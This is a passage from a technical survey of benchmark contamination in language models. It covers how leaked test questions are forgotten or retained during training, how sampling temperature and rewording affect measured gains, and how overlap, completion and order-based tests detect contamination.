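(1 − learning rate × weight decay)^T

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the weights' old values. About 37% of an update is left after 33,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for language models. It describes 1/(learning rate × weight decay), here about 33,000 steps, as roughly the period over which the method averages updates.

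Bordt and colleagues tested whether weight decay causes forgetting by continuing to train the same contaminated model with four different settings. Stronger decay made it forget sooner. The forgetting period given by the formula ranged from about 120 steps at the strongest setting to tens of thousands at the usual 0.1. In all four runs, the model forgot faster than the formula alone would predict, so the updates from new text must also have contributed. The model forgot even without weight decay, but more slowly, and after five further Chinchillas it still had a significant gain on questions with 144 copies.

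Since the formula requires only the learning rates and the weight decay, the researchers could apply it to models too large for their own experiments. They estimate that OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, assuming that Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. This evidence is indirect, and an early text can still affect a model after its own update has decayed, because it changed the model to which all later updates applied. The estimate for Llama also doesn't show whether the model forgot test questions in the other 90% of the data.

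### Copies that keep coming back

The effect of 144 copies disappeared only because a long stretch of clean text followed the last one. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens, 7 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. When copies appeared throughout training, 4 copies of a question raised accuracy by about one point, but 144 raised it by 19 points. So a model trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio can still have a badly inflated score if the test questions appear often enough.

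In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted copies of another set of questions only between the first and second Chinchilla. The model again forgot much of what it had learned from them. But for questions with 144 copies, the effect was still statistically significant after five more Chinchillas, and they say this was also true in the original study. "Completely forgotten" is therefore too strong for the most heavily repeated questions. The effect was also significant for the least repeated group but not for the groups in between, which Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute to differences between the groups of questions. Such differences also limit how precisely this design can measure a small remaining gain.

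Timing matters even when copies are scattered at random, since by chance some questions get most of their copies early and others late. Bordt and colleagues found that gains were largest for questions spread evenly through training, smaller for those seen mostly late, and smallest for those seen mostly early. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues also found that a model forgot text confined to the first quarter of training, but it retained text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Wei and colleagues put every copy into the last quarter, while Bordt and colleagues compared questions whose randomly placed copies happened to fall mostly late.

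### Capacity and dose

In *The Contamination Paradox*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why leaked questions can have a large effect in some models and almost none in others. In their account, memorisation depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test questions would reduce the training loss). They call the benchmark's share of the training tokens the dose and the change in benchmark performance the response.

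Training reduces the average loss over all tokens, so the incentive to memorise one question is roughly

(copies × tokens per copy ÷ all training tokens) × loss saved per token

Twelve copies of a 50-token question total 600 tokens, which is about 0.000012% of 5 billion tokens of training text and about 0.0000016% of 37 billion. With 37 billion tokens, memorising the question reduces the average loss much less, and the model may reduce it more by using the same parameters for other text. A question that the model already predicts well also has a small effect on the loss, however often it appears.

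A larger model can gain more from repeated test questions even when they make up a smaller share of its training text. In the table above, the largest model trained on about 13 times as much text as the smallest, so four copies made up about a 13th of the share. They still added almost 16 points, compared with 6 in the smallest model. Growing the model and the text together therefore does not make a few copies harmless. In these experiments, adding text without adding parameters did reduce their effect.

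The share of tokens is only a rough guide. Bordt and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 12 copies in about 32 billion tokens and gained 30 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model, which was about the same size, trained on 144 copies in 210 billion tokens, almost twice the share, but gained only 19. The two experiments used different training text and question formats, which may explain part of the gap. The share also doesn't reflect timing. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, 144 copies had a lasting effect when they kept appearing and a much smaller one when they stopped early.

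### Questions in other forms

Bordt and colleagues tested each model on the exact text they had planted. They left out reworded questions because results from such small models might understate the effect on larger ones. They cite earlier work in which a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gained over 20 points after training on rephrased benchmark questions.

Their tests were also multiple-choice, like most of Hubble's, so a gain of zero means only that whatever the model retained no longer changed its choices. Other tasks require the model to write out an answer. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) found that leaked translations inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model 2.5 times as much as those of a 1-billion-parameter one. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that fresh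 training text also weakens the effect of leaked copies when the model writes out mathematics solutions.

### A gain that returned after fine-tuning

Most models go through further training before release, and this can bring back a gain that had disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four small open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens contained five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but after the remaining 23 billion tokens they were close to those of the clean versions.

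Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' ordinary training questions, which did not include the test questions. Some models learned from worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and others attempted the problems and were rewarded, mainly for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The contaminated versions again scored higher, by more than 2 points in almost every case and by up to 4. Evidently they had retained something from the test questions that had not shown in their scores before this training.

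The individual differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error for one comparison is between 3 and 4 points by the researchers' formula. That probably overstates the uncertainty, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answered the same questions. Nearly all the models moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single difference. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did better on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, so part of the gain that returned may not have come from recalling exact questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks.

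### Reading an overlap report

An overlap report can show that test questions were in a model's training data, but if the model was trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, a few copies seen early in training may have no measurable effect on its score. Even a long match may not reveal the answer. When Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of their web text for their own benchmark questions, they found an ARC-Easy question about insulating an icehouse with all four options but no indication of which was right. Many BoolQ matches contained only the background passage. Questions with high overlap usually had under ten matches, far fewer than 144.

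The same report can also mean different things for different models. Five Chinchillas of clean text would be 7 trillion tokens for Llama 3 70B, which trained on 15 trillion. If the amount of text needed for forgetting grows in proportion to model size, even heavily repeated questions from the first half of its training should have had little direct effect on the score by the end of pretraining. For Llama 3.1 405B, five Chinchillas would be about 40 trillion tokens, and it trained on fewer than 16 trillion. Lightly repeated questions may still have faded, as they did in OLMo, but the experiment with 144 copies gives no similar reason to think that heavily repeated ones did.

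Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. None of these forgetting experiments shows whether tokens per total parameter or tokens per active parameter predicts how long such a model retains a test question. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2, one such model, was trained on 15.5 tokens per total parameter, which is below the Chinchilla ratio, but 484 per active parameter, which is about 24 times that ratio.

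An overlap report would be more useful if it included how many times each question appeared in training and when. Four copies in the first tenth of a long run are a much weaker reason to distrust a score than four in the last tenth. Developers who keep the order of their training data could report the timing, but an outside auditor who has only the text cannot determine it.

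## Copies of the MATH test set: memory that shows only under some conditions

On a multiple-choice test, even a faint memory of a question can help a model pick the right option. Many mathematics benchmarks instead require the model to write out a solution, and a program marks the final answer. MATH, one of the best known, is a collection of competition problems with worked solutions, and its test set has 5,000 problems. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues added copies of that test set to the training data of small models. The same model could score close to 100% or close to zero, depending on how they tested it.

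### From one copy to 3,162

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test set, including the solutions. Each added copy replaced some web text, so models given more copies did not train for longer.

The highest numbers of copies far exceed any accidental leak. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) reports an average of 193 tokens per MATH solution, so 3,162 copies of 5,000 solutions come to about 3 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio, the largest of these models would need only 6.9 billion training tokens in total. Even 100 copies would be about 1.4% of that.

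Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, and jumped at around 100 copies. The most contaminated models got nearly every problem right when they always chose the most likely next token. Models trained on no copies scored near zero, so almost all of a contaminated model's score came from training on the copies.

The researchers also found a bug in the marking program, a widely used evaluation tool from the research group EleutherAI. The program removed the notation that showed where the final answer was, then marked some correct answers as wrong. It gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of about 70%, so a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored the same. The bug remained until version 0.4.8, released in August 2025, so earlier MATH scores from the tool may be too low, whether or not the model had seen the problems.

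### What a single copy did

The test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the tokens of the test set, responded to much smaller doses than the score did. As researchers train larger models on more text, the loss usually falls along a curve of the form

loss = E + A / (training computation)^α

where A and α are constants fitted to the results. The term E, called the irreducible error, is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches, however much computation goes into training. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, models could get below the E of the clean training data. According to the fitted curve, no amount of further training on clean text would have predicted the test set as well.

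That comparison extrapolates a curve well beyond the models it was fitted to. The limit is also specific to one collection of web pages, and training text with more mathematics would probably have a lower one. Still, the fall in loss is good evidence that the models retained something from one copy, even at doses where they could solve hardly any of the problems. This is partial memorisation again, but it raises the score much less on a written test than it can on a multiple-choice one.

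### Why a written solution is harder to recall

To answer a multiple-choice question from memory, a model needs to produce one letter. To recite a solution, it has to choose hundreds of tokens in a row, each of which depends on those before it. Suppose that at every token the model stays on the stored text with probability q. For a solution of L tokens, the probability of getting through to the end is

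q × q × … × q = q^L

With q = 98%, the model reproduces a stored letter 98% of the time, a stored 50-token solution 36% of the time, and a stored 200-token solution 1.8% of the time.

This is a simplification, because some tokens are nearly certain given the previous ones, while others, such as the first word of a new step, are less so. The formula also counts every departure from the memorised text as a failure, although a model might write "thus" for "so" and still reach the right answer. But it does show how a model can have a low loss and still score poorly. If the average loss on a solution is ℓ per token, the average q (strictly, the geometric mean) is e^(−ℓ), so a loss of 0.02 corresponds to the 98% in the example. That loss is very low for ordinary text, but too high for a model to recite a long solution reliably when it picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities.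 The largest model with 3,162 copies had a loss of around 0.001, which by the same formula gives it an 82% chance of reciting a 200-token solution exactly.

In the heavily contaminated models, scores fell roughly exponentially with solution length, as the formula predicts. In models trained on fewer copies, scores followed something closer to a power law, which falls more slowly for long solutions. One possible reason is that these models had stored some solutions well and others badly. The badly stored ones would fail within a few dozen tokens, and the average over the rest would then decline more gently. The trends were similar in the models with 153 million and 344 million parameters.

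The most contaminated models predicted late tokens worse than early ones, even though they had seen the text thousands of times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only long solutions have late tokens. Just 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach 800 tokens, and the longest were harder to memorise throughout. So q is probably lower for long solutions, which also have more tokens to reproduce.

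### The effect of temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely one. At temperature 1, it draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. For any other temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 therefore favour the likely tokens even more, and temperatures above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance.

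The table applies this to the earlier example. At every step, the model gives the stored token a 98% probability and a single wrong token the other 2%.

| Temperature | Stays on the text for 1 token | For 50 tokens | For 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.96% | 98% | 92% |
| 1 | 98% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 2.7% | almost 0% |

The model has stored the same information in every row, but a tester would see perfect recall of the 200-token solution at temperature 0 and almost none at temperature 1.

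Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy also fell more on longer solutions. In the largest model, the same rise in temperature removed about 45% of the accuracy on short solutions and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens. Above temperature 1, a model's loss on the test set no longer predicted its score well.

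The researchers suggest that testers could raise the temperature and treat a steep fall in accuracy as a sign of memorisation. They reason that a model that works a problem out can reach the answer by many routes, while a model that recites has only one. This is plausible, but none of their models could solve MATH problems without training on copies of them, so the experiment had no capable, uncontaminated model for comparison. High temperatures also cause capable models to make errors, so a tester would have to know how steeply accuracy falls for a model of similar ability that hasn't seen the problems.

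Picking tokens at random can also reveal memorised text that temperature 0 misses. Llama 1 13B reproduced the passage from *The Great Gatsby* only when the program picked tokens at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example of how this can happen. One token of the memorised text was only the model's second choice, so at temperature 0 the model departed from the text at that point. Repeated attempts also make reproduction more likely. In the earlier example, the model reproduces a 200-token solution 1.8% of the time at temperature 1, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 83%. Scores on a benchmark that counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right could therefore still be badly inflated at that temperature.

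Some methods of detecting contamination have the same weakness as the score. Sela tested one that samples 50 answers to a question at temperature 0.8 and counts how many are nearly identical to the answer at temperature 0, since a model that has memorised a solution should keep repeating it. Sela trained a 410-million-parameter model on a small set of MATH problems that included ten copies of each leaked one. The method then distinguished leaked problems from unseen ones with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Two methods that use the model's token probabilities reached 98% and 99%. The sampling method reached 96% on GSM8K, but it mostly failed there too with fewer copies or when Sela trained only a small part of the model.

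Some tests that rely on sampled text are less fragile. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes an audit whose AUROC, averaged over six models, fell only from 0.811 to 0.771 as temperature rose from 0 to 1. The difference may arise because an audit can still detect fragments of stored text after the model stops following the solution.

### Training on similar problems

When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate set of training problems, scores rose for the lightly contaminated models and fell for the heavily contaminated ones. The training problems probably taught the lightly contaminated models something about how to answer. The heavily contaminated models could already recite many of the test solutions, and learning new solutions overwrote some of the memorised ones. A score can therefore fall after fine-tuning because it is less inflated, even if the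 model has become no worse at mathematics.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Kocyigit and Yildirim, in which fine-tuning restored a gain that had disappeared. But their models had trained on few copies, so they were closer to the lightly contaminated group. Kocyigit and Yildirim also compared a contaminated model with a clean one, whereas the MATH result comes from comparing each model with itself before and after fine-tuning. A model's score can fall during fine-tuning and still stay well above a clean model's.

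More web text also weakened the effect of the copies, even though these training runs used no weight decay. This agrees with what Bordt and colleagues found when they turned weight decay off.

### Reworded and renumbered problems

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which tested models on reworded MMLU questions, states the assumption behind such tests: a model that relies on familiar wording should do worse when the wording changes but the required knowledge does not. In the MATH experiment, the gains from contamination vanished on reworded problems and on problems with new numbers.

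It is fairly safe to conclude that these models had stored solutions that they could produce only after the original problem, and that these solutions did not help them with a close variant. It is less clear what this implies for stronger models. A model with 344 million parameters and a clean score near zero could not have solved a variant even if it had recalled a useful step from the stored solution. A more capable model might recognise the reworded problem, recall that step and work out the rest.

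The same floor hides any harm like that seen in Hubble's models on altered WinoGrande questions, because the MATH score is already near zero without contamination and can hardly fall.

### LeakScale: a stored answer that survives rewording

In LeakScale, published in September 2026, Singh found by contrast that the gain from exposure persisted after rewording. Each task is to fill in a missing value in a short program. In one type, a Python function has to return all records whose value is at least some threshold, which is 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task has its own random key, and a private list matches each key to a value. The value can't be worked out from the task. The prompt includes this fact and an instruction to guess if the model doesn't remember the value.

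The model picks one of the four values, and a program looks up how the completed code behaves on hidden test data. Singh checked in advance that exactly one value passes all the tests and that each of the others fails at least a quarter of them. A model that has never seen the link between key and value can only guess, so its clean score is 25%.

Singh used two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and two types of task, Python functions and SQL database queries, with 1,024 tasks of each type. For each combination of model and task type, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. One was trained on the links for half of the tasks and the other on the links for the remaining half. Every task therefore has one adapter that was trained on its link and one that was not, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the difference between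 their scores. Hubble's pairs of models share this advantage, but in each pair one model was trained on all the planted questions and the other on none.

The table gives accuracy on the original tasks, in percent, and the gain from exposure on three versions, in percentage points. For the last version, Singh renamed the tables, columns or data fields.

| Model and task type | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain, original | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
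|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording made practically no difference. Renaming reduced the gain in two of the four cases, but all the gains were still clearly above zero.

The gains are small considering that the models saw each link 32 times as part of the full task and 32 times as a bare question about the key. An unexposed model is wrong 75% of the time, so a gain of 10.7 points means the model stored and used about 14% of the links, and a gain of 3.2 points means it stored and used about 4%.

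These percentages depend on settings that Singh chose, so they don't estimate how much a leak on the web would inflate scores on an ordinary benchmark. Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, with factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and set the temperature to 0.7 in three cases and 1.8 for Gemma on SQL. Singh also trained each adapter only once, so the error ranges don't cover differences between training runs.

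The gain was largest at the highest temperature. The program allowed only the four listed values, so the model made a single choice, and L in the formula was close to 1. The same result would be surprising for a recited solution, which takes several hundred choices.

LeakScale's test of rewording is its most artificial part, because all three versions of a task keep the same key, the same four options and the same correct value. The model can recall the answer from the key, whatever the wording, much as a student might remember that the answer to question 17 is C. Ordinary benchmark questions have no such key, so a model has to recognise a reworded question from its content to recall the answer.

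### Solution text, links and methods

The two experiments disagree because the models had stored different things. In the MATH experiment, the model had stored a long solution that follows a particular problem. Changing the problem changes the tokens before the solution, so the model may never start reproducing the stored text, and if it does, a few unfamiliar tokens can make it deviate. In LeakScale, the model had stored a link from a key to a short answer, which it can use wherever the key appears. A model could also have learned a method from the leaked solutions, which would help with new numbers and might help with held-out questions.

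| What the model stored | New wording, same answer | New numbers, new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solution text tied to the exact problem | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| A link from a recognisable question to its answer | Gain remains | Gain disappears, and the old answer may replace a correct one |
| A method for such problems | Gain remains | Gain remains |

A benchmark score can reflect all three. Claude Opus 4.5's answer of 237 to the AIME problem did not follow from its own working, so it looks more like a stored link between problem and answer than recited text. The model might well have answered 237 again if the problem had been lightly reworded. Changing the numbers so that the answer is different is the better test for such a link, but the new problem has to be as hard as the old one.

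### How much a rewording test can miss

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested how well such changes work on more capable models. They took ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that showed no signs of contamination on five benchmarks, trained them on the test questions, and then altered the questions in up to 20 ways. For each alteration, they counted how often the clean and contaminated versions of a model differed in whether they got the altered question right. If the alteration cancels the effect of training on the test questions, the two versions should rarely differ.

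With the milder of two ways of contaminating the models, the results differed on 11.8% of the original MMLU questions. Replacing words with synonyms reduced this only to 11.2%, and changing the sentence structure left it at 11.8%. Part of that difference is not due to recall, because any further training turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong.

RepliQA gives a clearer picture because its questions are about invented people and places, so a model cannot know the answers from elsewhere. The two versions differed on 29.1% of the original questions, on 22.7% after synonym replacement, and on only 4.6% after translation into French and 3.4% after translation into Chinese. The models could evidently still use much of what they had stored when a few words changed, but hardly any of it in another language. No alteration that kept the meaning gave a significant improvement on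 all five benchmarks.

Heavier changes removed more of the effect, but they often changed what the question asked. One method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a longer question about elections in the United States, which made the benchmark's answer wrong. A model may therefore be marked wrong on the new version even if it has memorised nothing.

### Drops without memorisation

Scores can also fall on careful paraphrases for reasons unrelated to leaked questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several versions of each question at temperature 0. On GSM8K, average accuracy over all versions was 3.3 to 6.4 points below accuracy on the original wording. Part of that drop could come from paraphrases that changed the question, rather than from inflated scores on the original. People who compared the paraphrases with the originals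 judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing.

Rewording also improved some results. On 152 MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.2% on the originals and averaged 52.4% across all versions. For 22% of the problems, the result on the original wording differed from the result on most versions. Memory of the original could explain why a model gets a problem wrong after rewording, but not why it gets one right that it had previously missed. Because results often changed in both directions, solving a single problem only in its original wording is very weak evidence of memorisation.

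None of this rules out leaks, since GSM8K and MATH are old benchmarks and some of the 13 models may well have trained on them. It would help to separate the two explanations if a tester also reworded questions of the same kind that the model cannot have seen. The drop on those questions would show how much rewording alone lowers the score. If a model loses 5 points on the benchmark and 4 on the new questions, memory of the original wording accounts for about 1 point. A memorised link between question and answer that survives rewording could have raised the benchmark score further without affecting either drop.

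## Text that models complete word for word after its removal from training data

Completion tests check whether a model has memorised a question by examining the text it writes, whereas rewording tests use its scores. If a model completes a long passage word for word, that seems to show that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing such passages from the training data and training again.

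Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages. They deleted these passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest and gave it the same prompts. The new model still completed 40% of the deleted passages.

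In that run they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. In other runs they also deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared a shorter sequence of tokens with one of the passages. The table shows the results for models of the same size.

| Shared run that led to deletion | Training text kept | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
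| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

The strictest filter removed almost a third of all the training text, and the new model still completed about 1,650 passages.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with exact deletion, using 1,000 passages that a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had memorised. Their retrained model completed 74.4% of them. Many of the passages were software licences and other standard text, which probably explains the higher figure.

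Deleting the passages may have had even less effect than these figures suggest. Both teams chose passages that one particular model had completed, so a second model trained on the full data would probably have failed to complete some of them too. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw a sign of this when the original model completed the most passages at the checkpoint they had used to choose them. Part of the fall from 100% to 40% may therefore come from the selection rather than the deletion.

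### Near-copies, fragments and patterns

The model could still complete one passage word for word after exact copies were removed from its training data. The passage quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to a speedy and public trial. Other pages in the training data quote the same sentence with small differences. One leaves out a comma, and another replaces "speedy and public" with an ellipsis. None of these pages contains the deleted 50 tokens exactly, so the filter kept the pages and the model learned the sentence from them.

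The model could still complete other passages after their removal because it could assemble them from shorter fragments. One website introduces each topic with the same few sentences, which mention a selection of articles related to the topic, original articles from the site's library, and the table of contents. The topic's name recurs every few words, so pages on two different topics never share a run of 20 tokens. After the page on the history of the atomic nucleus was deleted, the model could still learn the sentences from pages on other topics and copy the name from the prompt.

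With the strictest filter, most of the text that the model still completed word for word was predictable. Given the ten times table up to "10 x 3 =", the model continued to 70. It also continued the alphabet, lists of dates and Roman numerals. Another passage it completed lists the first US presidents with their years in office. The model can't complete that list by following a pattern, but it could have learned the dates from sentences that word them differently.

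Liu and colleagues took a few randomly chosen texts that the model still completed after their removal, searched the training data for near-copies, and found some for every text. They found no case in which the model had composed a long, unpredictable passage without similar text to learn from. A verbatim completion of such a passage is therefore still good evidence that the model trained on something very close to it, but weaker evidence that it trained on a particular file, such as a benchmark's published test set.

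### Completing a text from damaged copies

Liu and colleagues then tried to produce the effect on purpose. They took passages of about 250 tokens, such as part of a news article, that were too recent to be in the models' training data. They damaged up to 2,000 copies of each passage, each in a different way, so that no copy shared a run of n tokens with the original. They trained existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these copies.

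Even the smallest model learned to complete the original word for word from copies with some kinds of damage. Larger models generally succeeded more often. Text lost from one copy remained in others, and the model combined them.

A dishonest developer could use the same approach to train on a benchmark and still report that an overlap search found nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore want developers to report other measures besides n-gram overlap. They also argue that a better similarity measure would not solve the whole problem. Making the damaged copies required the original, so information about the text entered the training data through the way the dataset was built, and comparing strings does not take that into account.

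### What "in the training data" means

The experiments show that nobody can say whether a benchmark item was in the training data without first defining "item" and "in the data". The item might be the exact wording, the wording with the answer, or the problem in any wording. Being in the data might require one unbroken copy, a copy with a few changes, or fragments spread over many documents.

The example here is an invented test question: "A baker fills 12 boxes with 6 rolls each and sells 9 boxes. How many rolls are left?" The table shows how four definitions would classify three texts that might be in the training data.

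| Training text | Exact copy | Shares a run of 8 words | Differs in at most 4 words | Same problem, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cook" in place of "baker" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three numbers changed | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Twelve trays hold six buns apiece. After nine trays are sold, how many buns remain?" | No | No | No | Yes |

Depending on the rule, an auditor could truthfully report that none, one or two of these texts contaminate the benchmark. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. Contamination rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same rule.

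Cooper and colleagues define membership in the training data using three explicit choices: a length for the text, a way of measuring how much two texts differ, and a tolerance. A text is a member if the data contains anything within that tolerance of it. A version of the Sixth Amendment missing one comma counts as a copy of the original if the tolerance is two tokens, but not if it is zero. On this definition, a non-member is a text with no near-copy in the data, which is a stricter condition than being held out of training.

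Once an auditor has chosen a rule for what counts as contamination, the training data determines whether a question is contaminated. But the rule has to suit the purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a score is inflated should care more about the reworded version of the rolls question than about an exact copy of half the original question, because the reworded version gives away the method and may give away the answer.

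### How often a completion test is wrong

Cooper and colleagues argue that completion can be reliable evidence, as long as the tester compares the results with those for unseen text. To show why the comparison matters, they use a method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. Its inventors had used it to extract a famous quotation by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce the same quotation, but the method also worked for a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model was trained.

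One solution is to score the suspect passage and a set of unseen control passages by the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. With 99 controls and an accepted false-positive rate of 1%, the suspect passage must score higher than all 99 to count as memorised. At 5%, it must score higher than the fifth-highest control. Text that is easy to guess, such as the ten times table, then does not look memorised, because comparable controls score just as high.

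The comparison can also reveal memorised text that an ordinary completion test would never find. For 50-token continuations from books, Cooper and colleagues found thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The model will practically never produce a continuation with a probability just above such a threshold, but that probability is still too high for a passage that was not in its training data.

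All this depends on well-matched controls. For completion tests on real benchmarks, such as MATH-500 or SWE-bench Verified, the ideal controls would be unpublished questions by the same authors, which testers rarely have. A poor match can produce false positives. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several membership signals and compares a suspect set of questions with an unseen one. When they compared the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, with the test questions, the method wrongly reported that three OLMo 2 models had been trained on the training questions. The two sets probably differ in difficulty or style.

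### Testing for the published order of questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares a benchmark's questions in their published order with the same questions in shuffled orders, which serve as controls. The test has a known false-positive rate, and it works if a model that trained on the file has learned the order of the questions.

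Suppose a benchmark has four questions, which its authors put in random order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. A model that never saw the file may still assign higher probability to some orders than others, but because the published order was chosen at random, the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 24, or about 4%.

For 1,000 questions there are far too many orders to try, so the tester draws a random sample. The p-value, which says how surprising the result would be without exposure, is

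p = (number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (number of shuffled orders + 1)

With 99 shuffles, p is 1/100 if none scores higher than the published order and 4/100 if three do. A tester who reports contamination only when p is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1 in 100 models that were not trained on the file. This holds however easy the questions are, because every order contains the same questions.

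With 99 shuffles, the smallest p-value is 0.01, and getting a much smaller one would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into groups, for example 50 groups of 20 neighbouring questions, and combine the evidence from all of them. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. If the model was not exposed to the file, these differences should average zero. Suppose they average 2, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is 5/√50, or about 0.7, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero and p is about 0.003.

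### What the order test can prove

Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The grouped version of their test did not detect the three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets at two copies, and they put the threshold at about four.

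The order test is more sensitive than judging texts one at a time. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted copies in the published training data of two open model families and found no usable signal in the loss on a text until the text appeared more than 1,000 times. Hubble's detectors needed far fewer copies, but Hubble's researchers had assigned the copies at random. The order test compares a file with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and it pools the evidence from many questions.

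A very small p-value is strong evidence that the model trained on the file in its published order, but it does not show that the model used any of the answers. A model could learn the order from a file that contains only the questions, without answering more of them correctly.

The order test can also miss serious score inflation. Hubble's most heavily copied questions inflated scores badly, but each copy was a separate document, so the models had no published order to learn and the test would have had nothing to detect. It would also miss questions that reach the training data one by one through forums, and reworded versions.

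The guarantee also fails if the published order was not random. If a file groups questions by topic or numbers them, for example, a model could prefer the published order without having seen it. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical text, and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged at least one of these models on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, so the researchers excluded those files. They recommend that benchmark authors shuffle their questions before publication and state that they did.

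When Oren and colleagues applied the test to four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, they found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was p = 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy. But they ran about 30 tests, and the chance of at least one result that low without contamination is about 3%. They treat the result as borderline. The high p-values in other tests don't prove that the benchmark files were absent from the training data, since the test usually misses a file that appears there only once.

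### Adding examples to the prompt

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), described in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026), compares the probability a model gives to a text on its own with the probability it gives to the same text after another example from the same dataset. The method does not depend on the order of a file. If the dataset is new to the model, the example usually helps it predict the text by showing the style, format and vocabulary. For instance, a GSM8K problem about pupils in a class became easier for an unexposed model to predict after a GSM8K problem about ticket prices.

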